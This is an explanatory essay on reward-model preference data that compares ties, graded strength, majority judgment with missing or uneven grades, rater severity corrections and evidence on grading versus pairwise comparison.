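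The formula is flawed because it measures how much the ten votes agree but ignores which output they favour. If the original rater chose A and all ten votes went to B, the margin is 1 and the loss pushes A's reward further above B's.

*ResponseRank* used agreement between human raters as a sign of preference strength, and matched the final RewardBench score of a plain Bradley-Terry model with about 30% fewer pairs. It also tried response time, because people may decide faster when their preference is strong, but this didn't help. Agreement is an indirect measure of strength, but it is useful if a developer already pays for several judgments per pair.

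### Learning the thresholds

Llama 2's margins have no underlying account of how a rater chooses between "slightly better" and "better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, supply one by extending the threshold idea to every degree of preference. Thresholds divide the line of possible reward gaps into intervals, with one interval for each label. The probability of a label is

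P(label) = σ(upper threshold − gap) − σ(lower threshold − gap)

For example, suppose the thresholds above zero are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching ones below zero. "Equal" lies between −0.5 and 0.5, "slightly better" between 0.5 and 1.5, "better" between 1.5 and 3, and "much better" above 3. If A's reward is 2 higher than B's, the probabilities are:

| B better (any degree) | Equal | A slightly better | A better | A much better |
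|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 11% | 20% | 35% | 27% |

A "slightly better" label is most probable when the reward gap between the two outputs is 1. Training on that label therefore narrows a gap of 2 and widens a gap of 0.5, whereas training on a plain Bradley-Terry win would widen both. With only the labels "better", "equal" and "worse" and matching thresholds, the formula is the Rao-Kupper model.

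Training adjusts the thresholds along with the rewards, so nobody has to decide in advance how far apart the rating labels are. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the thresholds must be symmetric around zero if raters treat "A is better than B" and "B is worse than A" alike. They also prove that a model that already places every training label in the right interval can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all rewards and thresholds together. They prevent this with a penalty on large thresholds, so the developer's settings still help determine the overall scale.

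They tested the method on two datasets with seven-level human labels, using three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Averaging their published scores over the six combinations gives:

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench, a harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Learned symmetric thresholds | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Loss weighted by degree | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Margins | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Fixed probability for each label | 73.8% | 59.9% |

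Learned thresholds have the best averages, though they beat all three alternatives in only 7 of the 12 individual comparisons. This advantage makes them a sensible default but is too small to be conclusive.

The evidence on degree of preference is stronger. On 448 test pairs, the model predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. When the researchers trained the other methods first and fitted thresholds afterwards, the best results were 16.1% and 48.7%. So learning the thresholds during training also changes the rewards.

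Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the average reward gap in wrongly ordered pairs fell from 3.8 with plain Bradley-Terry to 0.5. Some of that drop may only reflect a smaller reward scale, since their penalty limits the thresholds. But the number of wrongly ordered pairs, which doesn't depend on scale, also fell from 433 to 282.

The method tolerates a bias that affects the whole dataset. When the researchers shifted every label by one level, the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. But the method uses one set of thresholds for all raters. If one rater's "slightly better" is another's "much better", those thresholds have to be a compromise between the two, as with severe and lenient graders.

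### What it takes to recover absolute quality

A developer can therefore recover ties by letting raters report them, and strength of preference by letting raters describe it in words they use in roughly the same way. None of these methods recovers absolute quality. Every formula above depends only on the gap between the two outputs, so a pair of Poor outputs looks the same as a pair of Excellent ones.

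Two experiments got different results on how much the lost quality level matters for training. Both used DPO on pairs whose outputs already had quality scores. *AIR* (2025) found that training on pairs of good answers, such as 9 against 7, improved a model by 9.35 points more across its benchmarks than training on pairs of bad ones with the same difference. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found only a weak effect, but the two outputs in each of its pairs had identical scores, so there was little to learn from either the good pairs or the bad ones. *AIR* seems the better test, and a developer with only forced choices couldn't select pairs of good answers as it recommends.

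The frequency of ties might give some indication of how good the outputs are. Glickman found that two strong chess players draw more often than two weak ones with the same difference in rating. If raters also declared more ties between good outputs, a high tie rate would suggest high quality. But raters can declare a tie between two useless answers too, and a developer would need grades to find out whether ties are more common between good ones.

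Comparing outputs across prompts recovers some of the missing information about their level of quality. Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't require both outputs to answer the same prompt. If raters prefer a good recipe to a bad poem, their choices connect the two prompts' scores. But adding the same amount to every score leaves the model's predicted choices unchanged, so these comparisons can't show whether even the best output is acceptable.

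That takes a fixed point. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025), which rates AI models separately for each prompt, gets one from "both bad" votes. It imagines a fictitious bad competitor with a score of zero and makes "both bad" more likely when both real competitors have low scores. The simplest way to apply this idea to outputs is to treat "both bad" as a vote for the fictitious one, with probability

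1 / (1 + exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Two outputs with rewards of 2 each would then get this vote 6% of the time, and two with rewards of −2 each would get it 79% of the time, so the data now differ even though the difference in reward is zero within both pairs.

This works only if the developer keeps "both bad" separate from ties. *RSI Arena* codes both as half a vote to each side, which discards the information that both answers were bad and treats them as equally bad. In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), raters mark each generated video Pass or Fail. The researchers treat two passes as a tie, but not two fails, because one failed video may be much worse than the other. They also pair passes with fails from different prompts, so that the labels connect scores across prompts.

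"Both bad" and Fail are grades on a two-step scale, so they depend on how strict the rater is, a problem that comparisons avoided. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* found that "both are bad" votes became more common over time. After accounting for changes in prompts, models and the website, it attributes the rest of the rise to users' rising standards. The reference point that sets the level of the rewards can therefore move even when the outputs stay the same.

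## What missing grades do to a median

Grades set the level of a reward only for outputs that someone has graded. Voters in Orsay could grade every candidate, but nobody can read everything a language model writes, so a developer who wants majority grades has to take the median over whichever raters happened to see each output. The organisers of two French votes have faced a similar problem.

### Assigned and self-chosen grades

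LaPrimaire.org, the online primary of 2016, asked each voter to grade only five of the twelve candidates. Balinski and Laraki explain that the organisers wanted voters to compare the proposals carefully and thought all twelve would take too much time. Laraki and Varloot (2023) report in *Grading and ranking a large number of candidates* that each candidate received between 4,372 and 4,513 evaluations. If everyone graded all five, there were about 10,700 voters, and about 1,600 of them graded any given pair of candidates.

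Paris lets voters choose which projects to grade. The city began using majority judgment for its participatory budget in 2021, according to Renard's *Faut-il se méfier du jugement majoritaire ?* (2023). Ville de Paris' voter guide, *Le Jugement majoritaire, qu'est-ce que c'est ?*, lists four grades, roughly "I love it", "I like it", "Why not?" and "I'm not convinced". Few people could grade every project, since the 2025 vote covered 261 of them, 242 in particular districts, according to Ville de Paris' *Les lauréats 2025* (2025). Laraki and Varloot report that about 150,000 people voted in 2022 and every project received at least 1,000 grades, whereas several projects had received fewer than a hundred votes under the previous system.

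In both votes, the organisers converted each option's grades into percentages that add up to 100% and then applied majority judgment. This treats the people who didn't grade an option as if they would have graded it the same way as those who did.

For LaPrimaire.org that is a reasonable assumption, because the candidates each voter graded were chosen at random. With about 4,400 randomly drawn grades for a candidate, the share that are Good or better will, 19 times out of 20, be within 1.5 percentage points of what it would be if every voter had graded that candidate.

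The median is much less reliable when people choose what to grade. Imagine that 30% of residents love a proposed skate park and 70% are not convinced by it. If 60% of the first group grade the project but only 20% of the second do, 56% of its grades are "I love it", and that becomes its majority grade. Laraki and Varloot describe 1,000 grades per project in Paris as statistically representative. That seems too generous, because more grades reduce chance errors but don't make the people who chose to grade a project resemble those who didn't.

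A developer is in the same position as LaPrimaire.org if it assigns outputs to paid raters at random, and as Paris if it relies on users to grade answers when they feel like it.

### Three kinds of missing grade

Laraki and Varloot distinguish three cases:

- **Not eligible:** the organisers never asked the voter to grade this candidate.
- **Blank:** the voter asks to be left out, as a referee might when a paper is outside their field or creates a conflict of interest.
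- **Abstention:** the voter could have graded the candidate but didn't.

In reward data, the first case covers outputs that a rater was never assigned, and random assignment makes these gaps harmless on average. The second is like a "cannot judge" button. These blanks remove the raters who can't follow a proof, which may make the remaining panel both better informed and stricter. Abstentions are the most worrying, since a rater may skip an output because it is long and rambling, and the missing grade would then probably have been low.

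Their theory treats a rater who leaves a blank as if they were ineligible to grade, and considers two principles for abstentions. Under "who is silent is ignored", the result is the same as if the abstainer didn't exist. Under "who is silent consents", the result is the same as if the abstainer had given the output its final grade. The median of the submitted grades satisfies both. For example, if three raters say Good, Good and Poor, the majority grade is Good, and it stays Good if a fourth rater adds another Good.

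The second principle matters because it is linked to participation, the requirement that raters can never bring an output's grade closer to their own view by withholding their grade. Laraki and Varloot prove that the two are equivalent for a large family of rules that includes the majority grade. So a rater who thinks an output deserves Good, and cares only about that output's grade, has no reason to skip it. The guarantee doesn't cover the output's rank, so the no-show paradox can still occur.

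When k raters have graded an output, its majority grade is the one at position k/2, rounded up, counting from the worst. Laraki and Varloot's formula rounds down, which must be a slip. Rounding down would pick the second-lowest of five grades instead of the third, and would give position zero for a single grade.

### Counting a missing grade as the lowest

Another convention is to count a missing grade as the lowest one, as the researchers in Orsay did with blanks. Balinski and Laraki did the same with a US poll from March 2016 that asked whether each of five candidates would make a great, good, average, poor or terrible president. They counted "never heard of" as "terrible", which made no difference to the ranking because at most 9% of respondents answered "never heard of" for any candidate.

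In reward data, how a developer treats missing grades can determine an output's majority grade. Suppose 40 of 100 raters grade an output Excellent and the other 60 never see it. The output's majority grade is Excellent if the developer ignores the missing grades, but Poor if the developer counts them as Poor.

Counting a missing grade as the lowest grade makes some sense in an election, where becoming known is part of a candidate's job, but none for an output that the developer didn't show to anyone. It also gives every output the lowest majority grade whenever no more than half of the raters see each one. Only about 42% of LaPrimaire.org's voters graded each candidate, so this convention would have given all twelve candidates a majority grade of Insufficient. The tie-break would then have ranked them by how many voters gave them anything better.

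A more cautious approach is to work out which majority grades are still possible. Say 80 of 100 raters have graded an output, with 30 Excellents, 30 Goods and 20 Fairs. The majority grade is Good whether the other 20 would all say Poor or all say Excellent, so the missing grades can't change it. But in the example with 40 Excellents and 60 missing grades, every result from Poor to Excellent is possible. A developer usually buys grades from a tiny fraction of the raters whose opinions matter, so this method would almost never rule out any grade.

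Ignoring missing grades is therefore the better default when the developer randomly chose which evaluators saw which outputs, though it leaves some outputs with more grades than others.

### Outputs with unequal numbers of grades

Majority judgment breaks ties by removing grades one at a time from lists of equal length. If output A has three grades and output B has two, Laraki and Varloot write each of A's grades twice and each of B's three times, so both lists have six. This gives the same ranking as converting the grades to percentages. They prove that copying grades doesn't change the order of outputs that already had the same number of grades.

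The weakness of this method is that the percentages don't show how many people graded an output. A single Excellent becomes 100% Excellent, so an output with only that grade can rank above one with 900 Excellents and 100 Goods.

Missing grades can fill the top of a ranking with outputs that hardly anyone has checked. Suppose there are 2,000 equally good outputs, each of which 40% of raters would grade Excellent and 60% Good. If half of them get one grade each and the other half get five, about 400 of the first 1,000 will have only Excellent grades, compared with about 10 of the second. A developer who keeps the highest-ranked outputs for further training would mostly keep those with a single grade.

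LaPrimaire.org avoided the problem by giving every candidate nearly the same number of grades, and a developer can do the same. However, one panel may still be stricter than another of the same size.

### A severe panel and a lenient panel

We can extend the earlier example of a strict and a lenient rater to two panels of three raters each. The strict panel sees only output A, and the lenient panel sees only output B. The grades in brackets are those the raters would have given the output they didn't see.

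| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Three severe raters | Fair | (Poor) |
| Three lenient raters | (Excellent) | Good |
| Majority grade from the submitted grades | Fair | Good |
| Majority grade from all the grades | Fair | Poor |

All six raters prefer A, but B ranks higher. A would rank higher with the full set of grades, so the missing grades have distorted the reward by reversing the order of A and B.

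Averaging the grades has the same problem. With Poor coded as 0 and Excellent as 3, the submitted grades put B ahead 2 to 1, while the full set would put A ahead 2 to 1. A hundred times as many raters in the same pattern would produce the same error. Any one of the six raters could have ranked the outputs correctly by comparing them, because a rater's severity cancels out within a comparison.

In Laslier's example, 100 of 101 voters prefer the losing candidate, and Renard gives a version with verbal grades. This looks similar to the example with severe and lenient raters but has a different cause. No grades are missing, so collecting more from the same voters couldn't change the result. Whether that result is a mistake depends on whether one accepts the rule, whereas the result with severe and lenient raters is wrong by the rule's own standard.

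Some people object that voters understand grades differently. Laraki (2022) gives the familiar answer in *Electoral reform* that two Excellents have more in common than two first places. This is a fair reply when everyone grades every option, because a severe voter then marks all of them down, but it doesn't help when a severe rater marks down only the outputs they happened to receive.

The problem gets worse if evaluators aren't assigned to outputs at random. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of scientific peer review. Reviewers tend to receive papers close to their own expertise, and some prefer to review excellent papers while others prefer papers that are easy to reject. Some reviewers are also consistently harsh. Whether a paper is accepted may therefore depend more on its reviewers' habits than on its quality.

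The developer can't detect the error by any calculation from the six submitted grades, because the grades would be the same if all six raters were equally strict and B really were better. The developer has to assign the outputs differently, collect more grades, or make the raters more alike before they grade.

Defining each grade in a sentence is inexpensive and should reduce the differences between raters, though it is unlikely to remove them. Balinski and Laraki mention a ten-point pain scale on which 7 means pain that makes it hard to concentrate and interferes with sleep. A developer could define Fair as "answers the question but contains a minor error".

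### Random panels and shared panels

Random assignment stops severity from consistently favouring one output, but medians can still put two outputs in the wrong order. Suppose half of a large pool of raters are severe and half are lenient, with grades as in the example, and the developer randomly draws a separate panel for each output. If each panel has an odd number of raters, A's majority grade is Excellent when most of its panel is lenient and Fair otherwise. Likewise, B's is Good or Poor. B therefore ranks above A when A's panel is mostly severe and B's is mostly lenient, which happens a quarter of the time.

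In this case, the chance of an error under majority judgment is 25% whether each output has 3 raters or 301, because either type of rater is equally likely to form the majority at any panel size. Averaging puts B ahead only 11% of the time with panels of three, and the error disappears as the panels grow. An even split is the worst case for a median. If 60% of the pool is lenient, the chance of an error under majority judgment falls from 23% with 3 raters per output to 2% with 101, though few developers would pay for 101 grades of one output.

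A better solution is to have the same panel grade every output for a given prompt. A mostly lenient panel would grade A Excellent and B Good, and a mostly severe panel would grade A Fair and B Poor, so A would rank first either way. This needn't require more grades, since three raters who each grade eight outputs produce as many grades as 24 raters who grade one output each. It also takes less reading, because only three people have to read the prompt instead of 24.

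One drawback is that all the outputs for that prompt then depend on the tastes of the same three people. Another is that raters who see eight outputs together may grade them relative to one another instead of on an absolute scale. Grades for different prompts still come from different panels and so aren't comparable, but this matters only to a developer who pools outputs across prompts or needs to know whether an output is acceptable.

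Sharing a panel seems worth these drawbacks. It gives majority judgment much of the protection that comparisons have against differences in how severely raters grade, and it still lets raters say that all eight outputs are bad.

### Stand-in grades

Laraki and Varloot propose another remedy, which they call a phantom-proxy mechanism. When a rater wasn't eligible to grade an output or left it blank, the developer estimates a grade from the rater's other grades and adds it to the output's list. A simple estimate is the average of all the grades the rater gave. The majority grade is then the median of the real and estimated grades.

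In the severity example, each severe rater's average is Fair, so output B gets three estimated Fairs in addition to its three real Goods. Each lenient rater's average is Good, so output A gets three estimated Goods in addition to its three real Fairs. Both outputs now have three Fairs and three Goods, so they tie. The estimates remove B's undeserved lead, but they can't show that A is better, because no rater has graded both outputs.

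Laraki and Varloot prove that misreporting still can't bring an output's grade closer to the view of a rater who graded it. But raters can now influence outputs they were never asked to grade. A rater who wants output B to do badly can grade everything else Poor, which lowers their estimated grade for B. The only way to rule this out is to make each output's grade depend only on whether and how raters graded that output, which prevents the estimates from using a rater's other grades.

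Estimated grades can also outweigh the grades from people who saw the output. Suppose three of ten raters grade an output Excellent, and the other seven, who didn't see it, are each assigned their average grade of Fair. Its majority grade is then Fair. Laraki and Varloot prove that a rule in this family can guarantee respect for unanimous grades only if it uses no estimated grades. For LaPrimaire.org, seven twelfths of each candidate's grades would have been estimates.

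A rater's average can also be low either because the rater is severe or because they received bad outputs. If the developer can't tell which, a grade estimated from that average may penalise an output for someone else's bad outputs. Estimated grades therefore seem a poor choice for reward data, in which most grades are missing.

### Putting raters on a common scale

To distinguish severe raters from raters who saw bad outputs, the developer has to use the outputs that raters have in common. Adjusting each rater's scores separately isn't enough. One rater might score three outputs worth 1, 2 and 3, while another scores three worth 3, 4 and 5. If the developer stretches each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1, the outputs worth 2 and 4 both get 0.5. Allouah and colleagues prove that reasonable methods of this kind can't always recover even a preference that all raters share.

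Their own algorithm, Mehestan, works with numerical scores and has four steps:

1. Stretch each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. Find pairs of outputs that two raters both scored, where each rater gave the two outputs different scores. Compare the sizes of the raters' gaps, and rescale each rater's scores by an average of these ratios.
3. Compare the levels of the raters' scores on shared outputs, and shift each rater's scores up or down by an average of the differences.
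4. Combine the adjusted scores for each output with a modified median.

Allouah and colleagues give an example with four outputs and two equally large groups of raters. Group 1 scores the first three outputs and group 2 the last three, each on its own scale. With enough raters, the steps work out like this:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
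| Group 1's scores | −3 | −2 | 0 | |
| Group 2's scores | | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Group 1 after stretching | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | |
| Group 2 after stretching | | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Group 1 after shifting | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.83 | |
| Group 2 after shifting | | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.17 |

After stretching, both groups have a gap of 0.67 between outputs 2 and 3, so they need no further rescaling. But group 1's scores for these outputs are 0.33 higher than group 2's, so the algorithm moves each group halfway towards the other. The two groups now agree, and the gaps between the four outputs are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 1, as they are for the true values.

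The modified median is a safeguard against dishonest raters. An ordinary median protects an output well if it has many honest raters, but a single dishonest rater can give any score to an output that nobody else has graded. Allouah and colleagues instead choose the score z that minimises

z²/(2L) + the sum of the distances between z and the raters' scores

The first term pulls the score towards zero, and each rater can move it by at most L. If L is 0.1, one rater who scores an output 10 raises its score only to 0.1. It takes ten raters who all score an output 1 to raise its score to 1. This also solves the problem of the single Excellent, since an output now needs several supporters to reach the top.

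The drawback is that outputs with few raters stay near zero however good they are. Mehestan uses a seventh of the overall limit in this step, which strengthens the pull towards zero. With three to five raters per output, a strict limit would remove most of the differences the reward is supposed to measure. A developer who trusts the raters should choose a looser limit.

Allouah and colleagues prove that no rater can change any output's final score by more than L. They also prove that the algorithm recovers the true values, up to a change of scale and a shift, under three conditions. All raters must have the same preferences and differ only in their scales, every two raters must share a pair of outputs that each of them scored differently, and every output must have enough raters. A sufficient number is

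(8/L) × (largest gap between true values / smallest gap)²

For the four outputs in the table, this comes to 128/L. If L is 0.1, the guarantee requires more than 1,280 raters per output. Fewer may be enough in practice, but we can conclude little from the theorem about panels of five.

The researchers simulated 150 raters and 300 options. Each rater saw the true values of a random selection of options, expressed on a personal scale. To make the missing scores less random, the researchers removed the scores from half of the raters for the best fifth of the options, and the scores from the other half for the worst fifth. They measured how well each method's results correlated with the true values.

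The plain median failed to recover the true values. Stretching each rater's scores before taking the median worked better, but it didn't fully recover them even when raters scored many options. Mehestan recovered them once there were enough scores, but when scores were very scarce it did worse than the simpler method because too few raters had scored the same options. A limit of 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when all raters were honest and helped considerably when some were malicious.

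This is good evidence that overlap between raters is valuable, but weaker evidence for using Mehestan on AI outputs. Real raters disagree about quality as well as about scales, and a rater choosing from only four words can't reproduce a scale exactly. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no method that limits each rater's influence in this way can always recover a preference that only a majority of raters hold. The developer must also code the words as numbers, which majority judgment was meant to avoid.

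With paid raters, a simpler way to create overlap is to have everyone first grade the same set of perhaps twenty outputs, from which the developer can estimate each person's severity. This is practical if each rater goes on to grade hundreds of outputs but wasteful if most grade only a few. Allouah and colleagues warn that methods based on a reference set usually don't limit the influence of malicious raters, but this matters less when the developer knows who the raters are.

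Grades can still be useful when we don't know how severe each rater is. Allouah and colleagues cite a proof by Jingyan Wang and Nihar Shah that scores can support better estimates than comparisons do, even if each rater distorts the scale arbitrarily, as long as the distortion preserves the order of the options.

### Panels of three to five

Even when raters are equally strict, the median of a few grades is unreliable if opinions are split. Suppose 55% of all raters would grade an output Good and 45% would grade it Poor, so that the majority grade should be Good. A random panel gives Poor surprisingly often:

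| Raters on the panel | Chance that the majority grade is Poor |
|---|---|
| 3 | 43% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 101 | 16% |
| 1,001 | Less than 0.1% |

Adding a fourth rater makes the result worse, because with an even number of grades the majority grade is the lower of the two middle ones. In this example, an output with four grades has a 39% chance of getting Good, while an equally good output with three has a 57% chance. The convention hardly matters with thousands of voters, but it does when one rater drops out of a panel of five. Converting the grades to percentages doesn't help, since two Goods and two Poors are still half Good and half Poor. Developers should use panels with an odd number of raters and replace anyone who drops out.

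Somewhat larger groups can have the same trouble. Kemm (2023), in *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections*, imagines 21 students who are choosing between a high ropes course and a zoo, with the grades "Cool!", "Nice", "Ok" and "Help, no!". These grades fit Kemm's description:

| Students | Ropes course | Zoo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 enthusiastic | Cool! | Nice |
| 10 unenthusiastic | Ok | Help, no! |
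| 1 neutral | Ok | Nice |

In another case of the no-show paradox, all but one of the students prefer the ropes course, but the zoo wins with a majority grade of Nice to the ropes course's Ok. If one enthusiastic student is absent, the zoo's majority grade drops to "Help, no!" and the ropes course wins.

Kemm notes that majority judgment with only three grades does not have this problem. A shorter scale might therefore suit small panels, although raters could make fewer distinctions between outputs.

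A shared panel can also rank outputs wrongly if a rater skips one of them. Suppose one severe rater and two lenient ones from the earlier example all prefer A. If they grade everything, A's majority grade is Excellent and B's is Good. If one of the lenient raters skips A, A's remaining grades are Fair and Excellent. Its majority grade is then the lower of the two, Fair, and B ranks first.

The developer could compare A and B using only the two raters who graded both. A's majority grade would then be Fair and B's Poor, which restores the right order. But each pair of outputs would depend on a different set of raters, and the results could form a cycle. Asking the rater for the missing grade is safer.

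## Whether people grade or compare more reliably

Asking a rater for a missing grade helps only if the grade is reliable, which supporters of pairwise comparison doubt. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this doubt to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people tell two things apart more reliably than they rate one thing alone.

Researchers usually test whether grading or comparing is more reliable by checking whether raters agree. But raters can agree and still be wrong, for example if they all pick the longer answer. Researchers can instead show raters outputs whose correct order is already known, but then they must decide in advance what makes one output better than another.

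### Two methods, 51 lawyers

Yang and colleagues took the second approach. They chose 30 legal tasks from a private benchmark, such as drafting questions for a first interview with a client. They had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 answer each task at three levels of quality by prompting it to aim for excellent, good or intermediate depth, precision, completeness and so on.

The raters were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three with a checklist (a rubric) or made a forced choice between the two answers in each of the three possible pairs. Lawyers switched methods from one task to the next, so they never used both on the same task.

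| Measure | Comparisons | Checklist scores |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgments that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the judgments | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A rank correlation is 1 if two orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The figure of 0.908 overstates the accuracy of the lawyers' individual comparisons, because each pair of levels on each task received 17 comparisons on average. If each comparison is right 67% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. In a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang points out that with enough independent raters, even 51% accuracy would push the correlation towards 1.

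Most reward data have one judgment per pair, so the more relevant result is 67% for comparisons against 54% for checklist scores, which is still a clear advantage for comparisons. Pooling more checklist scores might not close the gap, because their average reflects the qualities the checklist rewards, which may not be what the researchers varied.

### The longer answer

The higher-level answers were also longer. Excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones, and a lawyer who always picked the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons.

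To see how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons that involved an excellent answer. They kept the excellent answer, which had been the longer of the two, but had the model write a new lower-level answer that was longer than it by about the same amount. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and nothing else changed, the win rate at equal length is halfway between the two figures, at 57.0%. Under these assumptions, length accounts for 13.3 points, or about two thirds, of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The remaining 7.0 points are uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 13.2.

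That leaves comparisons not far above the 54.2% for checklists. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since nobody repeated the checklist scoring with the lengths reversed. Length may also be part of quality in legal work, where a longer answer can cover more exceptions. The new answers may have been better as well as longer. But a large part of the advantage of comparisons could come from length, which is very easy to see when two answers are side by side.

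The results by experience also raise doubts about the intended order. Lawyers with at most seven years' experience preferred the higher-level answer in about 74% of comparisons, while those with 20 years or more did so in only 56%. If the levels measured legal quality well, the most experienced lawyers should have preferred the higher-level answer more often. Only seven lawyers were in the most experienced group, so the difference may be due to chance, but it could also mean that senior lawyers are less impressed by length.

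### A checklist is not a grade

The checklists had between 2 and 26 criteria, each worth a set number of points, with deductions for faults such as invented facts. One checklist gave points for mentioning particular phrases from a witness's testimony. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on a single criterion, about three quarters of the results were ties. A lawyer who found an answer brilliant could report that only if the checklist had a criterion for what made it brilliant.

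Results from the AI models that repeated the task suggest that the checklists were the main problem. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the higher-level answer in 89% of comparisons, but gave that answer the higher checklist score only 47% of the time. A model that can identify the higher-level answer this often should be able to score the answers in the right order, unless the checklist measures something other than their level.

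An overall grade is more like a comparison, because the rater forms a general impression and then reports it. Yang and colleagues didn't collect overall grades, so their result is good evidence against using these checklists to rank answers but weak evidence against majority judgment. The difference in time doesn't apply to majority judgment either, because choosing one word is much quicker than working through 26 criteria. But an overall grade could be less reliable than a checklist score, because a checklist gives every rater the same standard.

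### Overall scores from the same raters

*JudgmentBench* leaves open how well overall scores would do. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgments, gives a more direct comparison. It measured how closely each person's ranking matched the group's consensus. The correlations ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 when people compared items in pairs, and from 0.714 to 0.870 when they scored items one at a time.

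This modest advantage for comparisons may come partly from the amount of data. To rank items by comparing them, a person has to judge many of them more than once, so some errors cancel out.

However, a rank correlation doesn't capture the biggest weakness of grades, which is that raters use the scale differently. Someone who marks everything one point lower than everyone else still produces the same ranking. The raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores at the ends of the scale (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. In a partial evaluation, such differences can decide which output wins, so grades are probably at a greater disadvantage in reward data than these correlations suggest.

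Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found almost no difference between grading and comparing. They took 720 prompts from a public dataset, each with two responses by a language model. Two of their 33 graduate students judged each prompt. Each student graded both responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the two, with "None" allowed as an answer. The researchers then converted the grades into preferences.

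| How often two students agreed | From grades | From comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 54% | 59% |
| Same verdict, or at least one saw no difference | 86% | 81% |
| Kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Comparisons led to slightly more identical verdicts than grades did, but also to more direct contradictions. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that preference data are of higher quality. This is the best test of the two methods on AI outputs, since the same students judged the same responses in both ways. However, the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, which may have lowered agreement under both methods. Each student also graded both responses to a prompt, so subtracting one grade from the other cancelled out the student's severity, which would not have happened if different students had graded the two responses.

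### When the same person gives two verdicts

When a student both graded and compared the same pair, the two methods gave the same verdict only 60% of the time and opposite verdicts 12% of the time. Two different students using the same method agreed almost as often, so switching methods changed the verdict nearly as much as switching students.

Some of the students' inconsistency is ordinary, since people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* contradicted themselves about a third of the time when they repeated a comparison. The two experiments differ too much to subtract one rate from the other exactly, but most of the students' inconsistency might have appeared even if they had used one method twice.

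Dsouza and Kovatchev think that grades and comparisons measure partly different things, because the pairs students disagreed on under one method had only about a 25% overlap with those they disagreed on under the other. That argument is weak when each pair has two judges. Whether two people disagree about a pair is largely chance, so the disputed pairs would probably change if either method were repeated.

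People may look for different things when they grade and when they compare. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had 13 crowd workers grade responses from 1 to 7 and another 13 compare the same responses in pairs, with the option of calling two responses equal. In one example, the workers who compared preferred the denser response and found the other dull, while those who graded marked the denser one down for not following the instructions.

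After combining three workers' verdicts under each method, they found that grades and comparisons disagreed on 59.4% of 500 pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58%, but its tables show that this was the figure for an AI judge.) The full results show what kind of disagreement it was:

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grades: equal** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
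| **Grades: response 1** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Grades: response 2** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The largest part of the disagreement, 27.5 percentage points, consists of pairs with equal grades but a winner in the comparison. Another 17.5 points are pairs with different grades but a tie in the comparison. Only 14.2 points are pairs where the two methods produced opposite winners. So in about three quarters of the disagreement, one method produced a tie and the other a preference.

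The remaining quarter is still a lot. Where both methods picked a winner, they picked different ones about a third of the time. Overall, the two sets of verdicts matched on 41% of pairs, which is surprisingly weak agreement given that unrelated verdicts with the same totals would match on 33%. However, Bansal and colleagues used different workers for each method, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between people. The students, who used both methods, were far more consistent.

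### Grading two outputs side by side

Bansal and colleagues also collected grades from annotators who saw both responses to a prompt at once. They converted both these grades and the grades given to each response separately into preferences. The two sets of preferences disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs.

Under majority judgment, an option's result is unaffected by the other options only if raters' grades for it are too. The experiment suggests that the other options may affect grades, but it can't show how large the effect is, because the two sets of grades would have differed even if raters had graded the options separately both times.

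The grades from a shared panel may therefore be partly relative, which matters most to a developer who needs to know whether the best output is good enough. Mixing outputs for several prompts, so that no rater grades two answers to the same prompt in a row, should weaken the effect, but raters then have to read each prompt more than once.

### Each method can favour its own model

The choice between grading and comparing also affects how a developer measures success. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on grades and another on comparisons, using judgments by GPT-3.5-Turbo because human ones would have cost too much. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 responses by a small language model to each of 553 new prompts. Human workers both compared and graded the picks against reference answers from an older OpenAI model.

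The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the win rate of a randomly chosen response:

| How people judged the results | Reward model trained on grades | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Grades | 5.0 | 4.3 |

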